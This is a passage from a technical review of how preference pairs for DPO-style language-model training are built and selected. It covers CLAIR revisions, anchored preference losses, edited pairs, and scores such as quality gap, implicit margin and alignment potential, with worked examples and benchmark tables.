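The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on CLAIR pairs and on three other datasets built from the same prompts. In the first, GPT-4-turbo judged two of the model's own answers. The second reused answers from other models and the judgements already in UltraFeedback. The third was a control called Stronger Preferred, in which GPT-4-turbo wrote a new chosen response instead of revising the model's answer. CLAIR and this control use the same strong model to write the chosen response, but only CLAIR produces pairs of related responses.

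They measured the results on the June and August 2024 versions of MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions with known answers. The table gives the change in score at the best of 18 checkpoints. APO-zero is the loss they designed for data like CLAIR's. The last column uses the training method that worked best for each dataset.

| Preference pairs | Shared tokens | DPO, June | APO-zero, June | DPO, August | Best method, August |
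|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR | 43% | +0.55 | +7.65 | +5.05 | +5.95 |
| Own answers, judged | 39% | +4.00 | +4.65 | +5.20 | +5.35 |
| Other models' answers, judged | 18% | +1.10 | +0.80 | +4.30 | +4.80 |
| Stronger Preferred | 24% | −5.00 | −1.70 | −3.10 | +5.05 |

With either loss, CLAIR beat the control by more than five points on the June version, so having a strong model write the chosen responses doesn't fully explain the result. GPT-4-turbo's new answers, the control's chosen responses, made much worse preference pairs with the student's own answers than the CLAIR revisions did, even though they were better examples to imitate. On the August version, imitating them raised the score by 5.05 points, more than any other method using the control dataset, while imitating the CLAIR revisions raised it by only 2.70.

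The control doesn't show that closeness itself made the difference. Every chosen response in Stronger Preferred was entirely in GPT-4-turbo's style and every rejected one in the student's, so the model could lower its loss by recognising the writer. The safety experiments by Wang and colleagues paired responses in the same way and had the same kind of failure. Pairs made by judging two of the model's own answers also remove this shortcut, without any editing, and they shared only slightly fewer tokens than CLAIR's. They did better than CLAIR under DPO in June and about as well in August. Much of CLAIR's advantage over the control may come from making the writer harder to recognise.

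CLAIR's lead over judged answers is also uncertain. The June version of the test has 988 questions, so a score near 45 per cent has a standard error of about 1.6 points. Choosing the best of 18 checkpoints on the test itself also inflates every figure. The average gain across all checkpoints was 2.93 points for CLAIR with APO-zero and 1.60 for judged answers with their best loss. More than half of CLAIR's 7.65-point gain came from trivia questions, where accuracy rose from 34 to 49 per cent, while accuracy on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, fell from 44 to 39 per cent. On AlpacaEval, judged answers did better, with a best gain of 7.6 points compared with 5.1 for CLAIR.

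### Why close pairs may need a different loss

DPO worked poorly on CLAIR pairs in June even though APO-zero gave the best result in the whole experiment. *Anchored preference optimisation* (APO) is a family of losses that control whether each response becomes more or less likely than it was under the reference model, as well as the difference between the two. Let $r_w$ and $r_l$ be β times the change in log probability of the chosen and rejected responses. The two main versions are

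$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{zero}} = -\sigma(r_w) + \sigma(r_l), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{down}} = \sigma(r_w) - \sigma(r_w - r_l)$$

APO-zero trains the model to make the chosen response more likely than it was at the start and the rejected response less likely. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues recommend it when the chosen responses are better than what the model already writes. APO-down trains the model to make both responses less likely, with a larger drop for the rejected one, and suits chosen responses that are worse than the model's own.

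The next table compares two possible outcomes of training with β = 0.1. Lower values are better for every loss.

| Change in log probability, chosen | Change in log probability, rejected | DPO | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +15 | −15 | 0.05 | −0.64 | −0.13 |
| −30 | −60 | 0.05 | −0.04 | −0.91 |

Both outcomes have the same DPO loss because the implicit margin is 3 in each. The developer wants only the first, because a revision that corrects the model's mistakes should become more likely. The second is likelihood displacement, where the chosen response becomes less likely, and it is a particular risk with close pairs.

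APO-zero doesn't prevent this from the first step. Its training step moves the parameters along

$$\beta\,\big[\sigma'(r_w)\,g_w - \sigma'(r_l)\,g_l\big], \qquad \sigma'(r) = \sigma(r)\big(1-\sigma(r)\big)$$

At the start, both weights are 1/4, so the step has the same direction as DPO's and half its length. Later, the two losses give steps in different directions. If the chosen response has lost 5 in log probability and the rejected one 30, the weights are 0.235 and 0.045, so the chosen gradient counts about five times as much as the rejected one, and the chosen response can recover. In the earlier numerical example of overlapping gradients, a ratio that high makes both responses more likely.

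This fits the training records. On held-out pairs, DPO behaved like APO-zero at first, then like APO-down, with falling probabilities. APO-zero ended with the highest probabilities for both chosen and rejected responses. On CLAIR pairs, APO-down reduced the June score by 1.05 points even at its best checkpoint.

The case for a special loss is weaker on the August questions, where DPO gained 5.05 points from CLAIR pairs and APO-zero gained 5.95. Jiang and colleagues also got good results from edited pairs with ordinary DPO. One likely reason is that they went through their data only once, while D'Oosterlinck and colleagues went through theirs 18 times, which gives the probabilities much longer to fall.

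APO-zero's advantage doesn't extend to ordinary pairs either. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) tuned eight losses separately and trained models on UltraFeedback. For a 3-billion-parameter model, the losses performed about equally well. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the four losses that compare the two responses, including DPO, all did better than the four that score each response separately, including APO-zero. DPO's lead over APO-zero was small, at 19.0 against 17.3 per cent on Arena-Hard. Gorbatovski and colleagues didn't test revised pairs, so the CLAIR experiments are the only evidence a developer has on how APO-zero performs with them.

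Another remedy is to fine-tune the model on the revisions before DPO, so that it becomes more likely to write them itself. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (2025) does this with expert revisions of a model's answers, which are reliable but unlike what the model would usually write. The *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025), which describes a deployed model, gives minimal differences between responses as a reason for adding the DPOP penalty.

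### Editing without a stronger model

The cleanest evidence that close pairs help comes from an experiment that needed no skilled editor to make them. In *SPaR*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked a model to write stories that begin with one given sentence and end with another. Each rejected response lacked one of the two sentences, and each chosen response had both. The chosen response told the same story as the rejected one in the close pairs and a different story in the others.

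Both kinds of pair have the same intended difference, and the correct response follows the instruction equally well in each. Training on the close pairs improved the model's accuracy, while training on pairs with different stories reduced it. This supports the argument about weakly related pairs more directly than any result from BMC or CLAIR, because the story varied from pair to pair and so was very unlikely to be a consistent shortcut.

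A companion task asked for a given number of copies of a letter, in upper or lower case. The rejected response was always in lower case. When the chosen response was in upper case, the model quickly learned to write capitals but learned to count less well than when both responses were in lower case. The irrelevant difference in case was the same in every mixed-case pair, so this result illustrates a shortcut rather than gradient noise.

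Cheng and colleagues then applied the idea to realistic instructions. A copy of the model, called the refiner, finds responses that break an instruction and searches through successive revisions until one satisfies it. The model is then trained with ordinary DPO on pairs made up of a failed response and its successful revision. After three rounds, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had improved from 77.9 to 81.8 per cent on IFEval, a set of instructions that a program can check. A method in which the model judges its own independent responses reached 79.3 per cent.

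Leaving out the revisions lowered one of the IFEval scores by 2.6 points and the score on a second benchmark, FollowBench, by 3.1. The revised pairs were modestly closer, with an average text similarity of 0.90 compared with 0.85 for independent samples, and the gain was also modest. The smaller models had some outside help, because their refiners were trained on a stronger model's judgements and corrections. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model acted as its own refiner without that training and improved from 83.4 to 86.1 per cent.

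### Edited pairs since 2025

Later studies also build pairs by editing, but they don't repeat the comparison between a revised response and a new one from the same writer, so that result still rests on models from 2024. They do add evidence about how large the edit should be.

*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026) trains a model to draft replies to patients' messages. For a theme a reply might cover, an editing model adds relevant content to a base response to make an enhanced version, and removes content to make a corrupted one. The researchers compared four sets of 8,000 pairs: enhanced over base, base over corrupted, enhanced over corrupted, and an even mixture. Enhanced over corrupted gave the best overall score. These two versions come from the same base response but differ most in content, which suggests that an edit should stay on one subject and change it substantially.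 The same model also edited both versions, so its style is less likely to reveal which one is preferred.

*Reflective Preference Optimization (RPO)* (2025) argues that two responses sampled from one model are often so alike in style and meaning that training on them is slow and noisy, so it uses hints to help the model produce a better response. Jiang and colleagues, by contrast, had complained that independent responses are too unrelated. Both can be right, because two answers from the same model may differ in many small ways and still be almost equal in quality.

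The theory in *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) doesn't favour either side. It derives the ideal source of rejected responses when the chosen ones come from the reference model. If the target model $\pi^*$ is the one the developer hopes to reach, rejected responses should come from

$$\pi_l(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\pi^*(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}$$

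With β = 0.1, a response that the target model should write 100 times as often as the reference model appears about 0.63 times as often among the rejected responses as among the chosen ones, before rescaling. The ideal rejected responses are therefore only slightly worse on average than the chosen ones. But the formula describes all the rejected responses to a prompt together, so it fits pairs made by editing and pairs drawn independently equally well.

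Removing irrelevant differences has helped newer models too. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) teaches models new facts through further pretraining, then uses preference pairs designed to reduce differences in style. On all three models tested, from the Llama, Qwen3 and Gemma 4 families, this worked better than further pretraining alone, while ordinary DPO worked worse. Besides differing in style, many of the ordinary pairs had a rejected response that was factually correct. Ordinary DPO did the most harm to Qwen3, for which only 13 per cent of the rejected responses were factually wrong, and almost none to Gemma 4, for which 73 per cent were. A pair can't teach the model which facts are true if both responses are correct, however similar their style.

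Editing suits mathematics because a program can check whether the correction worked. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) samples two attempts at each problem. If one is right and the other wrong, they form an ordinary pair. If both are wrong, the method corrects a failed attempt and uses the correction as the chosen response. Editing then supplies pairs for problems where independent sampling would produce none, an advantage separate from closeness.

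An even closer pair would contain only the step where the reasoning first goes wrong and its replacement. *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (2026) has an editor write the replacement and trains the model to imitate it. It also describes a DPO version, in which the replacement is chosen and the original step is rejected. Everything before the mistake would then be part of the prompt and couldn't add noise. The paper leaves a systematic comparison of the two versions to future work.

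Users of writing and coding assistants also produce close pairs whenever they correct a draft. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) studies how to learn from such corrections, including by treating the user's version as chosen and the assistant's as rejected. Users have no reason to change text they are happy with, so their edits may be closer to minimal than a language model's. But each edit also reflects one person's taste, and the paper warns that the users who supplied the edits may want different things from the users the model later serves.

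## Measuring how informative a pair is

Sampling several responses to each prompt soon produces more candidate pairs than are worth training on. Choosing among them requires a score for each pair, which can be based on the texts alone, a judge's assessment of them, the model's own probabilities, or the model's gradients. These methods are listed roughly in order of increasing compute, and they often rank different pairs as best.

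### Text similarity

The cheapest scores compare the two texts. Three common ones are the edit distance as a fraction of the longer text, the Jaccard overlap and the cosine similarity of embeddings:

$$d = \frac{\text{edits}(y_w, y_l)}{\max(|y_w|, |y_l|)}, \qquad J = \frac{|W \cap L|}{|W \cup L|}, \qquad c = \frac{\langle e_w, e_l \rangle}{\lVert e_w \rVert\,\lVert e_l \rVert}$$

$W$ and $L$ are the sets of distinct words or tokens in the chosen and rejected responses. $e_w$ and $e_l$ are the responses' embeddings, which are vectors that a separate model produces to represent each response's meaning. An ordinary processor can calculate $d$ and $J$ almost instantly, while computing the embeddings requires running a small model once per response.

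None of the three measures depends on the quality of the responses. In the earlier examples about the Moon, "384,000 km" and "150,000 km" made a good pair, while "384,000 km" and "380,000 km" had a small quality gap. Each pair differs in one word out of seven, so both have an edit distance of 0.14 and a Jaccard overlap of 0.75. Jaccard overlap also ignores word order. "Venus is hotter than Mercury" and "Mercury is hotter than Venus" have an overlap of 1, although only one is true. Paraphrases have similar embeddings, but a single wrong figure may hardly change an embedding. The CHES score instead compares the model's internal states, and it predicts likelihood displacement rather than how useful a pair is.

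Similarity is more useful when combined with a judge's scores. Huang and Goyal's DCRM relates the quality gap to the distance between the responses, so that pairs of similar responses with a large gap score highest. A simple version divides the gap between the judge's scores by the edit distance in words. For the four Moon pairs, this gives 49 for the pair with no defect, 12 for the pair with the irrelevant difference, 8 for the weakly related pair and 7 for the pair with the small gap. The best pair has the highest ratio, but the polite and impolite answers come second because the judge gave points for politeness.

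### Quality gap and implicit margin

Computing the quality gap $\Delta = r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)$ takes one reward-model run or judge call per response. Preference variance summarises the same scores over a whole prompt, and selection by reasoning quality applies the gap to one aspect of an answer. The gap doesn't depend on how good the responses are in absolute terms, so a pair scored 9 and 6 counts the same as one scored 5 and 2. Pan and colleagues warn that the selected data must therefore include enough high-reward responses as well as clear preferences.

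The quality gap also doesn't depend on what the model already knows. To account for that, a developer can use the implicit margin $m$, which requires running the trained model and the reference model once each over both responses. But every implicit margin is zero before training starts, so filtering the data beforehand requires another measure.

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, compute the margin from two existing versions of another model, one from before preference training and one from after. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, split the dataset randomly in half, train a model on each half, and measure its margins on the other half. They do this for three splits, so they train six models, which takes about as much compute as three full DPO runs. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in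 *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, use the reward from SimPO, a response's average log probability per token. This needs only one model and no training, but it measures which response is already more probable under the model, rather than what the model has learned from preferences.

Developers have good reasons to prefer a wide quality gap, which makes the label reliable, and a small implicit margin, which leaves something to learn. The two rules can conflict. Take four invented pairs, with the gap and the margin on the same scale:

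- The *learned* pair has a gap of 3 and a margin of 3.
- The *unlearned* pair has a gap of 3 and a margin of 0.
- The *ambiguous* pair has a gap of 0.2 and a margin of 0.
- The *suspect* pair has a gap of 0.2 and a margin of −2. The judge hardly distinguishes the responses and the model clearly prefers the rejected one, so the label is probably wrong.

The table shows how six measures score them. Higher scores mean that the measure favours the pair.

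| Measure | Learned | Unlearned | Ambiguous | Suspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality gap, $\Delta$ | 3 | 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Small margin, $-m$ | −3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Small margin, ignoring sign, $-\lvert m\rvert$ | −3 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Unlearned gap, $\Delta - m$ | 0 | 3 | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| Alignment potential, $\lvert\Delta\rvert - \lvert m\rvert$ | 0 | 3 | 0.2 | −1.8 |
| Weighted gap, $\sigma(-m)\,\Delta$ | 0.14 | 1.5 | 0.10 | 0.18 |

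The quality gap alone can't distinguish the learned pair from the unlearned one, and the implicit margin alone can't distinguish the unlearned pair from the ambiguous one. A developer who selects pairs with the smallest signed margins will pick the suspect pair first. All three measures that combine the gap and the margin rank the unlearned pair first, but two of them rank the suspect pair second.

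### Alignment potential

Huang and colleagues propose *alignment potential* to resolve the conflict. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an ideally trained model's implicit margin equals the true difference in reward, so the unlearned gap on a pair is $\Delta - m$. They reject this signed version of the measure because it is largest when the judge and the model strongly disagree, which is when the judge is most likely to be wrong.

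Huang and colleagues give the example of a question about what Zulu soldiers are called, with an instruction to reply "No answer" if the passage doesn't contain the answer. It doesn't, but the reward model scored a wrong answer 6.2 higher than "No answer". The language model favoured "No answer" by 5.5. The unlearned gap is therefore 6.2 + 5.5 = 11.7, nearly seven times the dataset's average, so this mislabelled pair would be among the first a developer selected. Taking absolute values gives an alignment potential of 6.2 − 5.5 = 0.7, below the average of about 1.3. Huang and colleagues also had GPT-4 recheck samples from the top tenth of pairs under each measure. GPT-4's judgements matched the reward model's labels more often for the pairs ranked by alignment potential.

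The absolute value also discards useful corrections. A pair with a gap of 3 and a margin of −3 has an alignment potential of 0, the same as a pair the model has already learned. If the label is right, the model strongly prefers the wrong response, and training needs to correct this. The signed version is therefore better when the labels come from a reliable source, such as a program that checks answers to mathematics problems. Alignment potential is safer when the labels come from a noisy judge and the model is already fairly good.

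Both versions require the two margins to be on the same scale, but margins from real scores aren't. Huang and colleagues divide each margin by its standard deviation across the dataset, then multiply the implicit margin by a constant α. If both standard deviations in the invented example are 1, the learned pair ranks above the ambiguous one only when α is less than about 0.93. The researchers used values of α between 0.5 and 5 in different experiments and list the need to tune it as a limitation.

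They also prove that choosing the pair whose margin is furthest from the ideal, in either direction, takes less than half as many training steps as choosing pairs at random. In a simulation with ten responses, random choice took about six times as many steps. The proof gives every response its own parameter and uses exact preference probabilities as labels, so it leaves out label noise and irrelevant differences. Under other assumptions, *Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (2025) proves that DPO can converge faster on pairs with large margins that agree with the model in training, so theory of this kind doesn't settle which pairs to choose.

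In their first experiment, Huang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B on 40 per cent of about 60,000 pairs. Selecting pairs by a wide quality gap, by a small implicit margin or by alignment potential worked better than selecting them at random, and alignment potential did best on both models. It beat random selection by 2.5 points on Llama and 6.2 points on Gemma in length-controlled win rate, and by 4.7 and 7.1 points on Arena-Hard.

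A second experiment gives exact figures for the comparison with the quality gap. The researchers started with 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts, had the model rewrite them into new prompts, and added the 10,000 new pairs that scored best on one measure or the other. As a control, they added unselected pairs for 10,000 more of the original prompts. The table shows length-controlled win rates.

| Model and training | Original prompts, no selection | Selected by quality gap | Selected by alignment potential |
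|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, DPO | 42.7 | 40.0 | 42.8 |
| Llama, SimPO | 35.8 | 41.1 | 43.8 |
| Gemma, DPO | 62.6 | 63.3 | 63.9 |
| Gemma, SimPO | 66.4 | 66.8 | 66.9 |

Alignment potential beat the quality gap by almost 3 points for Llama. For Gemma, the difference was at most 0.6 points, well within the benchmark's sampling error. For Llama trained with DPO, unselected pairs for ordinary prompts were as good as the pairs that alignment potential selected. The measure also benefited from a different α for each model, while the quality gap has no such setting. Alignment potential is probably a better guide than the quality gap alone, but the advantage is small and depends on the model.

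### Three kinds of hard pair

Researchers disagree most sharply about whether to select pairs that are hard for a model. Qi and colleagues recommend training on them. They keep the 10 per cent of pairs with the smallest implicit margins, and report that this subset gives better results than the full dataset in more than 67.5 per cent of cases. Their tests cover four datasets, which they use to train reward models and to train language models with DPO. Keeping between 10 and 15 per cent of the pairs worked best.

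Gao and colleagues recommend leaving hard pairs out. They measure difficulty by a pair's *validation loss*, which is the DPO loss from a model that never trained on that pair:

$$\text{VL} = -\log \sigma(m) = \log\left(1 + e^{-m}\right)$$

In experiments with four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters trained on UltraFeedback, including the hardest pairs lowered the win rate by 9.4 per cent on average. Selective DPO, which trains on only the easiest half of the dataset, raised win rates on AlpacaEval 2 by 9 to 16 per cent compared with ordinary DPO. Presenting the easy pairs in order of difficulty or in random order made little difference, so the benefit came from leaving out the harder pairs.

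The two groups use almost the same ranking. Validation loss falls steadily as the margin rises, so the pairs with the highest loss have the lowest signed margins. If both groups took their margins from the same model, Qi and colleagues would be training on the pairs that Gao and colleagues discard first.

The theoretical case for keeping pairs with small margins is weak. Qi and colleagues argue that a small margin gives a pair a high weight and so a large gradient. But the margins come from another model, and in the model being trained every pair starts with the same weight. A pair may also have a small margin because its two responses are nearly identical, which makes its gradient small whatever its weight. Qi and colleagues also describe negative margins as undesirable because they indicate a reversed preference, yet their ranking puts the most negative margins first.

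A low margin can mean that the model hasn't learned the pair yet, that the two responses are about equally good, or that the label is wrong. Which is most likely depends on what the model was trained on before the margin was measured. Qi and colleagues use a model that had already had its own preference training, so a low margin may only mean that this training didn't cover similar pairs. Gao and colleagues use models trained on the other half of the same dataset. If a model still doesn't prefer the chosen response after training on 30,000 similar pairs, the pair is more likely to be ambiguous, mislabelled or too difficult. This difference could explain how both groups got good results, although neither tested it.

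Gao and colleagues favour the last of those explanations, that the hardest pairs exceed the model's capacity. One piece of evidence is that models learn pairs in a consistent order. For each of 300 test pairs, they recorded the step after which the implicit margin stayed above 0.4. The order was similar across ten training runs of each model, and broadly similar across models. But ambiguous and mislabelled pairs would also be learned late in every run. In addition, at β = 0.01, the value in their main training runs, a margin of 0.4 requires the log-probability gap to widen by 40. The gap could hardly widen that much between two short or nearly identical responses, so this measure of difficulty probably also depends on length and similarity.

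To test whether the hard pairs were mislabelled, the researchers reversed the labels of the hardest 40 per cent. This didn't help, so they conclude that wrong labels are not the main problem. But the result only rules out that a clear majority of the labels were wrong. If 30 per cent of those pairs were mislabelled, reversing all of them would leave 70 per cent mislabelled. If most were near-ties, reversing them would make little difference. The hard pairs also did more harm on UltraFeedback, which has known labelling errors, than on a smaller and cleaner dataset.

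The strongest evidence for the capacity explanation comes from models of different sizes. On the cleaner dataset, the best share of pairs to keep rose from 64 per cent for a 3-billion-parameter model to 81 per cent for a 14-billion-parameter one. Wrong labels should harm large models too, so some of the hard pairs must have contained something that only the larger models could learn.

The safest approach for a developer is to add a quality score from a second source. A pair with a wide quality gap and a small margin is probably worth learning from, while a pair with a small quality gap is probably ambiguous or mislabelled, whatever its margin. Chen and colleagues' experiments, in which tied pairs made the model worse, support this.

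Some developers already combine these filters. In *DharmaOCR*, Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) train models to transcribe scanned documents. They sampled four transcriptions of each page and added a reference transcription, which gave 237,260 possible pairs. They kept 49,170 of these using judge scores and ideas from Selective DPO, and deliberately included endlessly repetitive transcriptions as rejected responses. DPO reduced such repetition from 1.01 to 0.40 per cent of pages for their 7-billion-parameter model, but without a run on unfiltered pairs we can't tell how much the filter contributed.

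### Scores based on gradients

A gradient-based score estimates what a training step on the pair would do. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization*, calculate how far one DPO step would raise the expected quality of the model's responses. If $q_w$ and $q_l$ are the quality scores of the two responses and the model is still close to the reference model, the estimate is

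$$\delta = \beta\,\sigma(-m)\Big[q_w\big(\lVert g_w \rVert^2 - \langle g_w, g_l \rangle\big) + q_l\big(\langle g_w, g_l \rangle - \lVert g_l \rVert^2\big)\Big]$$

The terms in round brackets are the changes in log probability that Yuan and colleagues derived for likelihood displacement. The score multiplies each response's change by its quality and adds the two products.

This estimate is flawed because it can change when a constant is added to every quality score, which shouldn't affect which pairs are useful. In the earlier example of overlapping gradients, the two changes are −1 and −4. With quality scores of 9 and 8, the square bracket equals −41, which suggests that the step would do harm. Subtracting 8.5 from both scores leaves the quality gap unchanged, but the result is now +1.5. The constant has no effect when the estimate is averaged over all the responses a model might give, but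 with only two responses it can reverse the sign.

Jin and colleagues don't use the full formula, because storing a gradient for every response would take too much storage. For a model with 8 billion parameters, one gradient takes up 16 gigabytes at two bytes per number. They assume instead that the two gradients are nearly at right angles and equally long. The score then reduces to a constant times the weighted gap in the earlier table, $\sigma(-m)\,\Delta$, which is no harder to compute than alignment potential. This also removes the dependence on a constant.

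The assumption ignores how the two responses are related. If their gradients have equal length but an angle θ between them, the full formula multiplies the quality gap by $1 - \cos\theta$, so it favours unrelated responses over closely related ones. The formula measures how far a step moves the model but doesn't penalise noise in that step.

Jin and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B to write in the style of particular users. They sampled ten responses per prompt and scored each by its word overlap with the user's own text. Training on pairs with the largest quality gap worked better than training on pairs chosen by the model's own implicit reward. On news headlines, for example, the overlap score rose from 0.196 to 0.251. Adding the weight $\sigma(-m)$ raised the headline score further to 0.264, but raised scores on the other three tasks by less than 0.003, so most of the benefit came from the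 quality gap. The researchers used the same kind of overlap score to select pairs and to test the models, which probably inflates the results both with and without the weight.

*Influence* scores compare a pair with examples of what the developer wants. The classical influence function estimates how the loss on a set of validation examples would change if one training example were removed. It requires the inverse of a matrix with a row and a column for every parameter, which is impossible to compute exactly for a large model. A simpler version considers only one training step. For a training pair $i$ and a validation pair $v$, the step changes the validation loss by about

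$$-\eta\beta^2\, w_i\, w_v\, \langle g^{(i)}, g^{(v)} \rangle$$

where η is the learning rate. A pair is useful if its gradient difference points the same way as those of the validation pairs. LESS, a method from 2024 that Qi and colleagues describe, selects examples for supervised fine-tuning by their estimated influence.

The inner product between a pair's gradient and the average gradient over the validation pairs comes closest to measuring the wanted difference, because that average approximates the wanted direction. But it ignores noise, so the unrelated pair and the closely related pair in the earlier worked example get the same score. Dividing by the length of the pair's gradient gives the related pair a higher score. The result also depends on the validation set. If its chosen responses are consistently longer than its rejected ones, pairs that teach the model to write longer answers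 will score higher.

The main obstacle is the compute and storage required. Each pair needs a backward pass through the model, and storing full gradients for 60,000 pairs would take almost a petabyte. A developer has to compress the gradients or calculate them for only a small part of the model.

### Choosing pairs before anyone labels them

When labels are expensive, the developer has to choose which pairs to label before knowing which response is better. *Active learning* methods estimate which comparisons would be most useful. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (2024) presents an early example for DPO. It uses human labels only for pairs where the model's uncertainty exceeds a threshold, and the model's own predictions as labels for the rest.

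A common formula for uncertainty, closely related to Fisher information, is $\sqrt{g^\top V^{-1} g}$, where $g$ is the difference between the two responses and the matrix $V$ is built from the differences in earlier comparisons. The uncertainty is high for a pair that differs in ways the earlier comparisons didn't cover. It is also high for long, unrelated responses, because $g$ is large for them, even if most of the difference is irrelevant.

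*ActiveDPO* (2025) computes its uncertainty criterion using the language model being trained, on the grounds that different models need different data. Qi and colleagues take the opposite view and reuse one selection for any model. Gao and colleagues' results support a compromise, because roughly the same pairs were hard for different models, but larger models could make use of more of them.

The broadest comparison of active methods comes from Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. For each UltraFeedback prompt, they had 30 language models write responses. A reward model that also estimates its own uncertainty then helped to choose two responses for a judge model to compare. They tested nine ways of choosing:

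- Four simple rules took two responses at random, the best and worst of all 30, the best of four with one of the others, or always the responses from Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B.
- InfoMax picked the pair whose outcome was most uncertain.
- Double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB come from research on finding the best option through comparisons, and tend to pick two strong responses.
- The researchers' own methods, DRTS and DeltaUCB, looked for a large quality gap. DRTS draws plausible rewards at random from the reward model's estimates and takes the highest and the lowest. DeltaUCB picks the pair in which one response could most plausibly beat the other.

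They trained the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model with DPO on each dataset, and separately trained a reward model on each. The table shows the gains over the starting model in percentage points. The DPO gain is an average over four benchmarks, and the reward model's gain is measured on RewardBench 2.

| Method | Responses to judge per prompt | Gain from DPO | Gain in reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
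| Random | 2 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Best of four with another | 4 | 3.6 | 28.7 |
| Best and worst of all | 30 | 11.1 | 31.8 |
| Qwen3 32B over 0.6B | 0 | 13.7 | 10.0 |
| InfoMax | 2 | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 2 | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| MaxMinLCB | 2 | 1.6 | 23.0 |
| DRTS | 2 | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | 12.0 | 33.9 |

For DPO, choosing the most uncertain comparison worked worse than choosing at random, while looking for a wide gap between the two responses worked far better. Models trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs from DRTS or DeltaUCB also beat models trained on 60,000 randomly chosen pairs. Most of DRTS's lead over random choice came from AlpacaEval 2, where it was ahead by 18.2 points, and TruthfulQA, where it was ahead by 8.7. It led by only about 2 to 3 points in mathematics and instruction-following.

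Results from double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB help show whether the gap or the chosen response matters more. Both methods found high-quality responses but compared them with other good ones, and the model learned little. Similarly, Xiao and colleagues found that an excellent chosen response was of limited use without a wide enough gap.

InfoMax did slightly better than random choice for reward models but worse for DPO. Shen and colleagues also found that informative comparisons improved reward models. A reward model must rank all kinds of responses, including ones of similar quality, so it benefits from varied comparisons. The fixed pair of Qwen models showed the opposite pattern, with the largest gain for DPO and by far the smallest for the reward model. Melikidze and colleagues attribute this to the lack of variety in its data. The same pairs were also much less effective when the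 researchers replaced DPO with SimPO or IPO, another preference loss.

DRTS and DeltaUCB reduce the amount of judging, but all 30 models still have to answer every prompt. They suit developers who pay people or an expensive judge for each comparison.

### A good selector can build poor pairs

Cieślak and Łubiński (2026) found in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* that a score that reliably picks the best response can still fail when used to build preference pairs. Their 1.5-billion-parameter language model proposed engine designs that had to be physically feasible and have the right mass. One learned score, $s_F$, predicted feasibility and another, $s_M$, predicted how well the mass fitted. They ranked designs by $w\,s_F + s_M$ for different weights $w$, or by a *gate* that first removed designs with low feasibility and then ranked the rest by mass.

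A weight of 0.005 selected well from a fixed set of designs, achieving 88 per cent of the possible improvement over picking at random, compared with 92 per cent for the gate and 10 per cent for a weight of 1. The researchers then used each rule to build 4,000 preference pairs and trained the model on them with DPO. The last column of the table shows how often a shared selector picked a successful design from 16 that the trained model produced. The contrasts are the average differences between the chosen and rejected designs.

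| Rule for building pairs | Feasibility contrast | Mass contrast | Pairs shared with the gate | Success after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | 0.48 | 0.63 | 100% | 75.8% |
| Weight 1 | 0.64 | 0.11 | 10% | 59.6% |
| Weight 0.005 | 0.13 | 0.82 | 21% | 57.1% |
| Weight 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 15% | 77.0% |

Pairs from the excellent selector gave the worst result. A selector only has to rank a good design first, while a preference pair also depends on which design is ranked last. With a weight of 0.005, the rejected designs usually had the wrong mass but were about as feasible as the chosen ones, so the model learned little about feasibility from these pairs. With a weight of 1, it learned little about mass. A weight of 0.1 gave a clear contrast in both and matched the gate, although the two rules shared only 15 per cent of their pairs.

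Cieślak and Łubiński turned this into a rule that picks the weight with the best balance of contrasts, and preregistered a test of it on programs that process heart recordings. The rule failed for all three model families they tried. For the Phi model, the balanced weight gave a success rate of 52.3 per cent, against 71.5 per cent for the gate. The best weight for selection reached 71.9 per cent, but 80 per cent of its pairs were the same as the gate's. On school mathematics, training on pairs from the gate and on pairs from a simple sum of the two scores produced equally good models.
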